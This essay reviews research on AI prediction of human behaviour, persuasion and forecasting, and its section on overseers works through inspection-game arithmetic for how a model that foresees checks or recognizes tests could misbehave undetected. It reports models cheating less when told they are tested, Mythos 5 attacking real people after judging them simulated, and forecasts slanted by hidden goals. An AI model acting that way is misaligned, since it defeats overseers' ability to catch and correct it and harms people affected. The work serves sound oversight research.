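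Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 much smaller models on the same data. On new people in familiar experiments, even a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which typically gave about 59% probability to the choice a person made. The best model without this training typically gave 52%. Larger models and more data of the same kind improved predictions only slightly. The models may be close to the limit of what can be predicted, because people may choose differently when they face the same gamble twice. Oh and Gobet note that the training method could instead be what limits them.

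These models use the content of the experiment and don't merely continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices. When the details of the options and the results of past choices were hidden, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 models beat the best untrained model. Much of their skill was therefore specific to the kinds of experiment they had learned from.

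Influencing someone usually requires predicting how they will behave in a new situation. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did several different tasks. Their model uses a person's behavior in one task, such as learning which of two options pays more, to predict that person's behavior in another, such as sharing money. When the two tasks came from different categories, the model typically gave the person's actual choices one to four percentage points more probability than the earlier Centaur model did. This modest gain depended on giving the model the right person's earlier behavior, so some personal tendencies do carry over between tasks.

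Other researchers build "digital twins", models that use information about one person to answer questions as that person would. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which the twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modeled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions in such models. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. A campaign that relied on simulated respondents might write separate messages for young and old voters who respond in much the same way.

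A correct prediction of what someone will do may not help anyone change it. Suppose a shop can send one discount voucher. Customer A has a 90% chance of buying with or without it. Customer B has a 20% chance without it and a 35% chance with it. If the shop sent the voucher to the customer most likely to buy, it would choose A, and the voucher would have no effect. The shop needs a causal forecast of how much the voucher would change each customer's chance of buying.

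Models seem to be weaker at this kind of prediction. *The AI interviewer* summarizes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a voucher might work on new customers but not on regular ones. Choosing the right message for each person requires predicting interactions.

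Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a model can predict a choice and give a plausible reason for it without having found the real cause. Someone might turn down a gamble because they dislike losses, dislike uncertainty, or weren't paying attention. All three would lead to the same refusal, but they call for different responses. Guaranteeing the stake would win over someone who fears losses, while someone who wasn't paying attention may only need a reminder.

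### What a large persuasion trial found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to move them toward a chosen position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group.

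The researchers varied several things to see what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

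The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the difference between them comes from how OpenAI trained them after their initial training on text. Asking the model for facts worked better than any other strategy, including popular ones such as storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Personal information added little, at most one point with any method of using it. One reason may be that the best message for one person is usually one that works well on nearly everybody. Suppose the general effects of the 100 messages have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each message also has a separate effect on each person, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the forecaster predicts both with a correlation of 0.5, the message-selection formula gives a gain of 2.5 points from using the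 general part alone and 2.8 points from using both.

The models also had limited information. They had each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it and, with some methods, nine further facts such as age and political party. A company that holds years of someone's private messages might predict much more about that person, but the trial didn't test this.

### Choosing replies by forecast

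If better prediction brings more influence, people should be more persuaded when a forecast picks the message. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, a separate persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the predicting model chose the one it expected to be most persuasive.

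With openly available models, this added 2.3 points. It made a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Prediction could therefore help a small group catch up with the largest companies, if the group can get enough conversations to learn from.

Selection added an average of only 0.6 points to the most advanced commercial models, with no gain in one experiment and 0.8 points in another. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the second model has less to choose from. This is consistent with the formula, in which the gain shrinks in proportion to the spread between candidates. Asking a strong model for 12 very different arguments might restore some of the benefit.

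This experiment shows that choosing replies by forecasting their effects can work, but it provides little evidence about the value of general forecasting skill. The second model had learned from tens of thousands of similar conversations, and nobody knows whether a model that is good at forecasting elections would choose replies any better. Researchers could test this by having an AI forecaster, a human campaign expert and a random draw each pick one message per issue from the same set of 100, across many issues. With 5,000 participants in each group and the spread of answers assumed earlier, a gain of 2.5 points over the random draw would be about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

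Choosing a model's replies for their persuasiveness also does not select for truth. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A campaign that wanted honest messages would have to check the facts separately.

### Limits on influence

One objection is that the effects are too small and brief to matter. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept between 36% and 42% of the initial change in opinion. If the extra 2.3 points from selection faded at the same rate, less than one point would remain.

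Repeating the conversation would increase the shift, but only up to a limit. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points and 60% of the total shift fades before the next one. The shift would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. People would probably also be harder to recruit outside an experiment that pays them.

Small effects still matter when a decision is close. If one side leads an election by 51% to 49%, the result changes if slightly more than 1% of all voters switch from the leader to the other side. But moving someone by a few points on an opinion scale usually won't change their vote, and the other side can use the same methods. A campaign would gain most if it had a good forecaster before its rivals did.

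People may also resist once they realize someone is steering them. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia et al., 2025) distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons or information, from manipulation, which often deceives them or shapes their decisions without their awareness. A true and relevant fact can still persuade someone who knows why the campaign chose it, whereas a fake friend on social media loses most of its influence when the target discovers the deception.

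People can also learn to exploit the forecaster. If a shop sends vouchers to customers who seem about to leave, some will abandon their shopping baskets to get one. Forecasts based on the shop's old data then overestimate how many customers need a voucher, so the shop gives discounts to people who would have paid full price.

Musulan and colleagues warn that influence campaigns can now identify susceptible people fairly easily from their online behavior. The gain from choosing whom to contact can be calculated in the same way as the gain from choosing a message. Suppose a message's effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the campaign's predictions have a correlation of only 0.3 with the actual effects. Contacting the tenth of people with the largest predicted effects would then raise the average effect by about 2.6 points compared with contacting people at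 random. Targeting could therefore be useful even where tailoring the message to each person is not.

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The British trial doesn't contradict the prediction about persuasion, because its participants lost nothing by changing a survey answer and it didn't compare the models with trained human persuaders. People have more reason to be careful when a mistake would cost them money. Researchers could test the prediction by paying participants and having AI systems and experienced salespeople try to talk them into giving up part of the payment for nothing in return.

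Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AI could still strongly influence choices in which people have little at stake, such as which of two similar phones to buy. It could also hold millions of conversations at once, which no team of salespeople could do.

### Predictions that limit a person's chances

A prediction can give whoever has it power over someone without changing that person's mind. In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news* (2026), an essay for *The Economist*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz points out that early humans hunted more easily because they could predict animals' behavior. In her book *Prophecy* (2026), she argues that predictions are often a way of exercising power, and that they make it harder to hold anyone accountable. AI now helps determine who gets a loan, a job, an apartment or an organ transplant, and the people subject to these decisions may lose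 control over their own lives.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 20%. An applicant whose true chance is 10% gets a forecast of 30%, so the bank turns them down. They can't show the forecast was wrong, because they never get a loan to repay. If the bank makes the opposite mistake and lends to someone likely to default, it will often find out. Its forecasts can therefore look well calibrated for borrowers while being far too pessimistic about the applicants it rejected.

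Accurate forecasts can also exclude people from opportunities. If a bank correctly gives each of 100 applicants a 30% chance of default, it refuses all of them, although about 70 would have repaid. A better forecaster could identify some of those 70, so that the bank could lend to them. Véliz's objection would still apply to the applicants the bank refused, who would lose a loan because of a default that has not happened.

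When several lenders use the same model, an applicant wrongly refused by one can find it much harder to get a loan from another. If each of five banks has a 30% chance of wrongly refusing a certain applicant, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse is about 0.2%. If they all use the same forecast, the chance is 30%.

Loan officers judged applicants before AI did, and they were often wrong or prejudiced, so a more accurate model may treat many applicants better. The bank can check this by lending to a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse and recording how many repay. Some of these borrowers would default, but the bank would also find good customers whom its rivals are turning away.

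## AI systems that foresee their overseers' moves

People have usually been able to predict their tools, crops and farm animals better than these could predict them. A shepherd, unlike the sheep, knows months ahead when the flock will be sheared. Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, suggests that such imbalances help determine who has power in a relationship and how stable the relationship is. AI may be the first thing people have made that can predict people's plans and beliefs better than people can predict it.

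Forecasting ability would matter a great deal where people oversee AI. Developers test a model before release, and afterwards people or other programs review some of what it does. They rarely review everything, because that costs too much. A system that could foresee which of its actions they would review would need to behave well only in those to pass.

### How often an overseer must check

In an inspection game, an overseer checks some of the time and the party being overseen decides whether to break a rule. Suppose an AI system that breaks the rule gains 1 point if nobody checks and loses 4 if somebody does. If the overseer checks 25% of the time, breaking the rule yields 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 points on average, so the system does better by obeying, as it does at any rate above the break-even point of 20%.

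Now suppose the system can guess whether a check is coming. It guesses right with probability a, both when a check is coming and when none is, and it breaks the rule only when it expects no check. If the overseer checks at rate q, the system's average gain is:

(1 − q) × a × 1 − q × (1 − a) × 4

The first term comes from the times when there is no check and the system correctly expects none. The second comes from checks it failed to foresee. The overseer deters the system if the second term is at least as large as the first, which means:

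q ÷ (1 − q) ≥ (a ÷ (1 − a)) × ¼

| Accuracy of the system's guesses | Checking rate needed |
|---|---|
| 50% (pure guesswork) | 20% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 70% | 37% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% |

If an AI system predicts its overseer's moves only slightly better than a coin toss, the overseer's work grows by a third. At 90% accuracy, the overseer needs about three and a half times as many checks, and at 99% it may as well check everything.

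Accuracy here doesn't mean the overall share of correct guesses, because a system can score well on that without any foresight. If the overseer checks 20% of the time, a system that never expects a check is right 80% of the time but misses every check.

### Random checks and their limits

The overseer can keep the system from predicting checks better than chance by using a truly random process, such as a hardware random-number generator, to decide separately for each action whether to check it. This works however good the forecaster is, because nothing that happened earlier affects the draw. Making the draw after the action is finished is safest, because a leak would then come too late to be useful. The overseer can even announce the rate, since a 25% chance of a check is enough to make the expected penalty for breaking the rule outweigh the gain.

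People who try to act randomly often fall into patterns. Suppose an inspector checks on 20% of days but never on two days in a row. The day after a check is then always safe for a violator, which leaves one day in five unprotected. The inspector checks 25% of the remaining days, which is enough to deter violations.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe how human agencies rotate their staff so that no overseer becomes too familiar with the organizations they regulate. The usual worry is that regulators will adopt the industry's way of thinking, but rotation should also make what an organization has learned about one inspector's habits less useful.

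A fixed quota can make a random schedule predictable. If an inspector must check exactly five of a month's 25 working days and picks them at random, all five fall within the first 20 days in 29% of months. Anyone who has kept count then knows there will be no checks in the last five days. The inspector can avoid this by giving each day a separate one-in-five chance of a check. The number of checks will then vary, averaging five a month but occasionally reaching nine or ten. The overseer needs spare staff for those months, because skipping the extra checks would bring back the quota.

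The share of actions checked also depends on the budget. A team that can review 200 actions a day checks 20% of them if the system takes 1,000. If the system takes 2,000, the team can check only 10%, and breaking the rule earns 0.5 on average. A forecaster could exploit this just by knowing that the day will be busy. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies the same constraint in welfare payments. The US Social Security Administration pays one benefit only to people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets, and it can't verify every claim.

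A check deters violations only if it can catch them. Suppose checking 20% of actions is enough when the check catches every violation. If it catches only half of a certain kind, the overseer must check 40% of actions to deter that kind. If it catches fewer than one in five, even checking every action is not enough. Randomizing the schedule doesn't fix this, because a system that can predict what the check misses doesn't need to predict when it will happen. Overseers can look for blind spots by planting known errors and counting how many the check catches.

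**Reactions.** The cost of 4 applies only if somebody acts on what the check finds. If the overseer follows up only half of its discoveries, the required rate again rises to 40%. Whether a company will suspend a profitable product over a minor violation is much like the questions in forecasting tournaments, where the best bots now match top humans. General forecasting skill may therefore help more in predicting how overseers respond to a discovery than in predicting the check itself. A rule that sets the response in advance leaves less to predict, as long as people follow it.

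### Why larger penalties can lead to fewer checks

Raising the penalty is a natural response to a system with foresight, but the overseer also responds to the change. With a penalty of 9 instead of 4, a checking rate of 10% would be enough to deter a system that can only guess.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game in which an AI "solver" may give a persuasive but wrong answer and an AI "auditor" decides whether to check it. Suppose a check costs the auditor 1, catching a violation is worth 10 to it, and false alarms cost nothing extra. Checking is then worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance of a violation. If the solver never misbehaved, the auditor would stop checking. If the auditor never checked, the solver would always misbehave. The only point at which neither wants to change is:

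checking rate = gain from a violation ÷ (gain + cost if caught) = 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

violation rate = cost of a check ÷ value of a catch = 1 ÷ 10 = 10%

Raising the penalty for being caught to 9 halves the checking rate to 10% but doesn't change the violation rate, because the penalty doesn't appear in the second formula. Reducing the cost of a check is more effective, and at a cost of 0.5 the violation rate falls to 5%.

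The solver can do all this without reasoning about penalties. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" to do something when its training makes the behavior more likely, and both the solver and the auditor in their experiments learned this way. They also point out that learners may not settle at the balance point and may keep cycling around it. To address this, they add a third program that keeps adjusting the rewards. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this reduced confident errors on programming tasks by up to 52%.

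Das and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about penalties. In their model, the overseer announces its checking rates first and keeps to them. They prove that larger penalties and cheaper audits never make such an overseer worse off. If the system can't foresee checks, a rate just above 20% is enough to stop every violation when the penalty is 4, and a rate just above 10% is enough when the penalty is 9.

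The larger penalty halves the checking in both models, but violations stop only in the model where the overseer keeps its promise. After a year of checks that find nothing, a manager who wants to save money will be tempted to cut them, and a good forecaster would expect the cut. An overseer could make its promise more credible by letting software draw the checks automatically, or by giving an outside regulator the power to require them.

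### Recognizing a test

Many checks are tests that developers run before release in invented situations. Running them at random times does not help if they are recognizable as tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it may be under test. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that it lets some models appear less dangerous in testing than they are.

Language models can already distinguish tests from real use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The classifier also correctly labelled existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model already represented them as artificial.

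Newer models often mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

This figure covers only tests, so it doesn't show how well the model can foresee a check. Suppose a system breaks rules only when it has not considered that it might be under test. If it considers this in 96% of both tests and ordinary work, its suspicion doesn't help it tell them apart, and the overseer in the game above still needs to check only 20% of the time. If it considers this in 96% of tests but only 5% of ordinary work, the overseer needs to check 86% of the time. A model can also consider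 that it might be under test without believing that it is.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave finished transcripts to separate copies of an older model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies correctly labelled 99% to 100% of ordinary tests and mislabelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. If a system with this ability faced no other checks and broke rules only when it saw no sign of a test, more than 95% of its work would have to consist of tests.

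That is a worst case, since the copies judged whole transcripts afterwards and only because someone asked. In its own reasoning, the model brought the subject up in only 27% of tests designed to reveal scheming and 0.018% of real use. Many of the clues that gave the tests away were also obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py", and overseers can remove them.

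### What models do when they suspect a test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated safety audits and found signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

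*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a closely related model, Claude Fable 5.2. On a task designed to tempt it to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

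By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that all six models it examined handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Models that behaved well only when tested would have done better in the tests.

Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose shifted their performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real work was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. These models tried to work out what their overseers wanted, often got it wrong, and apparently did worse as a result.

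The two findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behavior mentioned a test and revealed that the test was about behavior, which is close to stating its purpose. The two findings also came from different models.

A model can also suspect a test when there is none. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

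In the inspection game, a system that expects a check obeys the rule. Mythos 5 suspected a test and broke the rule, because it reasoned that an attack in a test would hurt nobody. Overseers therefore can't assume that a model will behave well when it suspects a test, and a model that is bad at telling tests from reality can also be dangerous.

### Reasoning about training

Overseers can also respond to what a model does by changing the model. A model that understood how training reinforces rewarded behavior could take this into account when choosing what to do.

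Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, noticed that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally discussed how its actions would shape future models. They were reading transcripts of standard tests that did not mention training, and they had not tried to elicit the behavior (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). In some cases the model reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehavior and make it more common later.

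In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them. Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning grew out of the model's attempts during training to work out how it would be scored. They want researchers to look for it during training, because researchers can't tell from the final version alone when the reasoning appeared or what effect it had.

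The transcripts don't show whether GLM-5.3's expectations were right. It was in effect making a causal forecast, and nobody trained two versions of the model to check that forecast. Models are still weak at conditional forecasts, so a model could reason about its training often and still predict the results badly.

### How to measure foresight of overseers

None of these studies asked a model for the probabilities of its overseers' next actions and then scored its answers. Hsu and Arnesen came closest, but their models guessed the purpose of a test, not whether somebody would check a particular action or how people would react to what they found.

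Researchers could fairly easily measure how well a model predicts which actions an overseer will check. They could describe the overseer's routine to the model, list several hundred actions, and ask how likely the overseer is to check each one. If the overseer checks 20% of actions, a forecaster who always answers 20% would get a Brier score of 0.160, where lower is better. A model that guesses correctly for 60% of checked actions and 60% of unchecked ones, and converts its guesses into well-calibrated probabilities, would score 0.156. At 90% accuracy on both, it would score 0.075.

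The first gap would raise the checking rate needed in the game from 20% to 27%, even though it looks small. An advantage of that size would take about 600 independent actions to reach two standard errors, while strong foresight would show up much sooner.

The same test would be useful to the overseer. If the checks are truly random, no forecaster can reliably beat 0.160. A model that did would have found a pattern in the schedule, which the overseer could then look for and remove. This assumes that the model reports what it expects.

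Overseers' reactions to violations are harder to study, because serious violations are rarely discovered and companies seldom publish how they responded. Researchers could start with drills in which reviewers respond to staged violations, though people may react differently when a real product is at stake.

### Overseers can forecast models too

Developers have an advantage over an AI system because they can put it in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it takes each action, while the system can't do this with the people who oversee it.

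Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use this to forecast how a new model will behave after release. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts how many replies contain each kind of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about which tools the new model used. Once the new model is public, they grade its real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

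The research covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the results, although the forecasts included a software update made after the release.

When the rate of a type of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of 13 (54%), about the same as chance.

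Predicting the actual rates was harder. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but anyone who knew the previous model's rates would also get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulations were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and they beat that assumption on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They did better where the rate changed a lot, beating it on 8 of 11.

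The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulations predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Without them, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could probably remove much of the error.

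The simulations also avoid most of the clues that reveal ordinary tests, because they start from real conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This similarity would bring the required checking rate in the inspection game back down to about 20%. Reasoning about the oversight process appeared in about 0.1% of both the simulations and the real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of the tests in two groups of safety tests.

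Simulating an agent that edits files and uses online services is harder, because running an untested model on real systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate those systems' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of past responses. A more capable model might still tell the endings apart.

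Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts. Forecasts based on old public conversations were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own conversations.

The method can't reliably detect rare but disastrous failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If the simulation finds no failures of some kind, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. A system that waited for one rare opportunity to misbehave would probably look harmless in such a simulation.

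The forecasts also depend on graders that can read the model's written reasoning and recognize deception in it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, finds that today's oversight methods largely work but rely on features of current models that may not last, including reasoning in readable text. The experts disagreed about how much staged tests of misbehavior reveal. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

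### When predicting overseers helps them

An AI system that predicts its overseers well could also serve them better. If it foresaw that they would object to a plan, it could ask before carrying it out. It could also help with a basic problem in training, which is that people sometimes reward an AI for something it did not do.

Suppose an evaluator gives a research summary top marks, believing that the AI checked all 40 of its sources, when it checked only 20. Training that takes the marks at face value will teach the AI that checking half the sources is fine. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the evaluator believed, so that training could treat the marks as approval of checking all 40. The paper tentatively suggests getting this model from the internal workings of large AI models, which may already represent people's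 beliefs. Even with a good model of the evaluator's beliefs, the marks may fit more than one account of what the evaluator values, and Lang and Forré work out when this ambiguity remains.

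## How to check a forecaster better than its checkers

If an AI system forecasts better than the people who check it, a checker who disagrees with one of its forecasts is usually further from the truth than the system is. The disagreement still carries some information. Suppose the system's forecasts are typically 5 percentage points off the true chance and an expert's are 10 points off, with independent errors. The best weighted average then puts 80% of the weight on the system's forecast, so if that forecast is 20% and the expert's is 50%, the best estimate is 26%. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar effect in real forecasts, where a less accurate model improved a more accurate forecast. But the expert can't tell from one disagreement whether the system's forecast is slanted or reflects something the expert missed.

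### Track records

One check is to wait and see what happens. Suppose a forecaster says 60% whenever the true chance is 50%. Among n such questions, the share that resolve yes has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √n, so the ten-point bias reaches two standard errors after 100 questions. In general, for questions with even odds:

questions needed = (1 ÷ bias)²

Detecting a five-point bias takes 400 questions, and detecting a two-point bias takes 2,500. Even these samples are too small to detect the bias reliably. Similarly, a test with 100 questions would miss a ten-point bias about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 200.

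ForecastBench has enough questions to reveal a large general bias within months. People who build their own forecasting bots have less evidence. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with 15 builders whose bots had won prizes. One said that testing a change takes at least 30 to 50 questions and perhaps more than 100, at about $1 each. Another had a bug that sometimes damaged the bot's instructions, but the bot's answers stayed plausible, which hid the problem. Some builders inspect a forecast mainly when it differs from the human crowd's. This works less well as bots catch up with the crowd, and one builder thought AI-generated forecasts had already made the crowd's forecasts unreliable for testing.

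### Slanted answers to a few questions

A good overall record can hide a bias on the questions that matter most. Suppose a forecaster answers 10,000 questions and reports the probabilities it believes on all but ten, where it shifts them by 20 percentage points. This worsens its average Brier score by 0.00004. Even someone who knew where to look would need about 25 such questions to detect the bias. Someone who didn't know could sort the questions into 40 topics and test each one, but about two topics would look biased by chance.

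Astral Codex Ten suggests several ways a model's forecasts could become biased. A company might bias its own model, or a government might impose a bias for political reasons, so that different countries' AIs would give different forecasts. Training text could also introduce an unintended bias. More speculatively, a system with goals of its own might forecast honestly except when a false forecast would serve those goals. For example, it might understate the risk of giving AI systems more access to a company's computers.

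Training on outcomes doesn't correct such a slant if the questions resolve too late for their outcomes to be used. In an inspection game, an overseer can hide which actions it will check. But a forecasting question includes its deadline, so a forecaster can easily tell that nobody will score its answer about 2040 for many years.

The single outcome in 2040 will prove little about whether the forecaster was honest. Suppose it believed the chance was 40% but said 20%. If the event happens, that outcome is only twice as likely under the honest forecast as under the false one. If it doesn't happen, that outcome is slightly more likely under the false forecast. By then, people will already have acted on the forecast.

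### Logical consistency

Probabilities must obey certain rules whatever happens later. The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and the chance that A and B both happen can't exceed the chance of A. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model forecasting the World Cup. If it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives only 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

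Fluri and colleagues tested whether two OpenAI models followed four rules, using 380 questions and variations on them. The table shows the share of cases in which each model strongly violated a rule.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
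| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A strong violation meant a gap of more than 20 points for the first two rules, but a gap of just over 4 points was enough for the last rule, which probably explains part of the high failure rate.

The same researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. It was usually consistent, but rotating or mirroring the board sometimes drastically changed its estimated chance of winning in positions where this makes no difference to the game. Letting it search eight times as many positions reduced such failures only by a factor of about three to seven. A superhuman forecaster might likewise make mistakes that a novice could recognize, but they could be rare enough that random checks would miss them. In chess, an algorithm designed to search for failures found up to nine times as many as random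 sampling.

### Inconsistency as a betting loss

Some contradictions are worse than others. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. A gambler could sell it a contract on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that such a gambler could guarantee in a simulated market where prices move with each trade. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, then:

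guaranteed profit = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110% instead of 100% and give a profit of 0.010, which the researchers count as a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points off, but they give a profit of 0.057 because a gap of that size is more serious near 0% or 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 58% of question pairs from forecasting platforms.

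A forecaster's consistency can give an early indication of its accuracy. Across the forecasters tested, inconsistency on one rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms, and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1, the correlations were only 0.60 and −0.36. The test included only a few models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the link may not hold for future forecasters. But consistency can be checked years before questions resolve, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028.

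A forecaster can satisfy several of the consistency rules without being any good, for example by always saying 50%. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why removing a contradiction may not help. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts have improved. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change made it less accurate.

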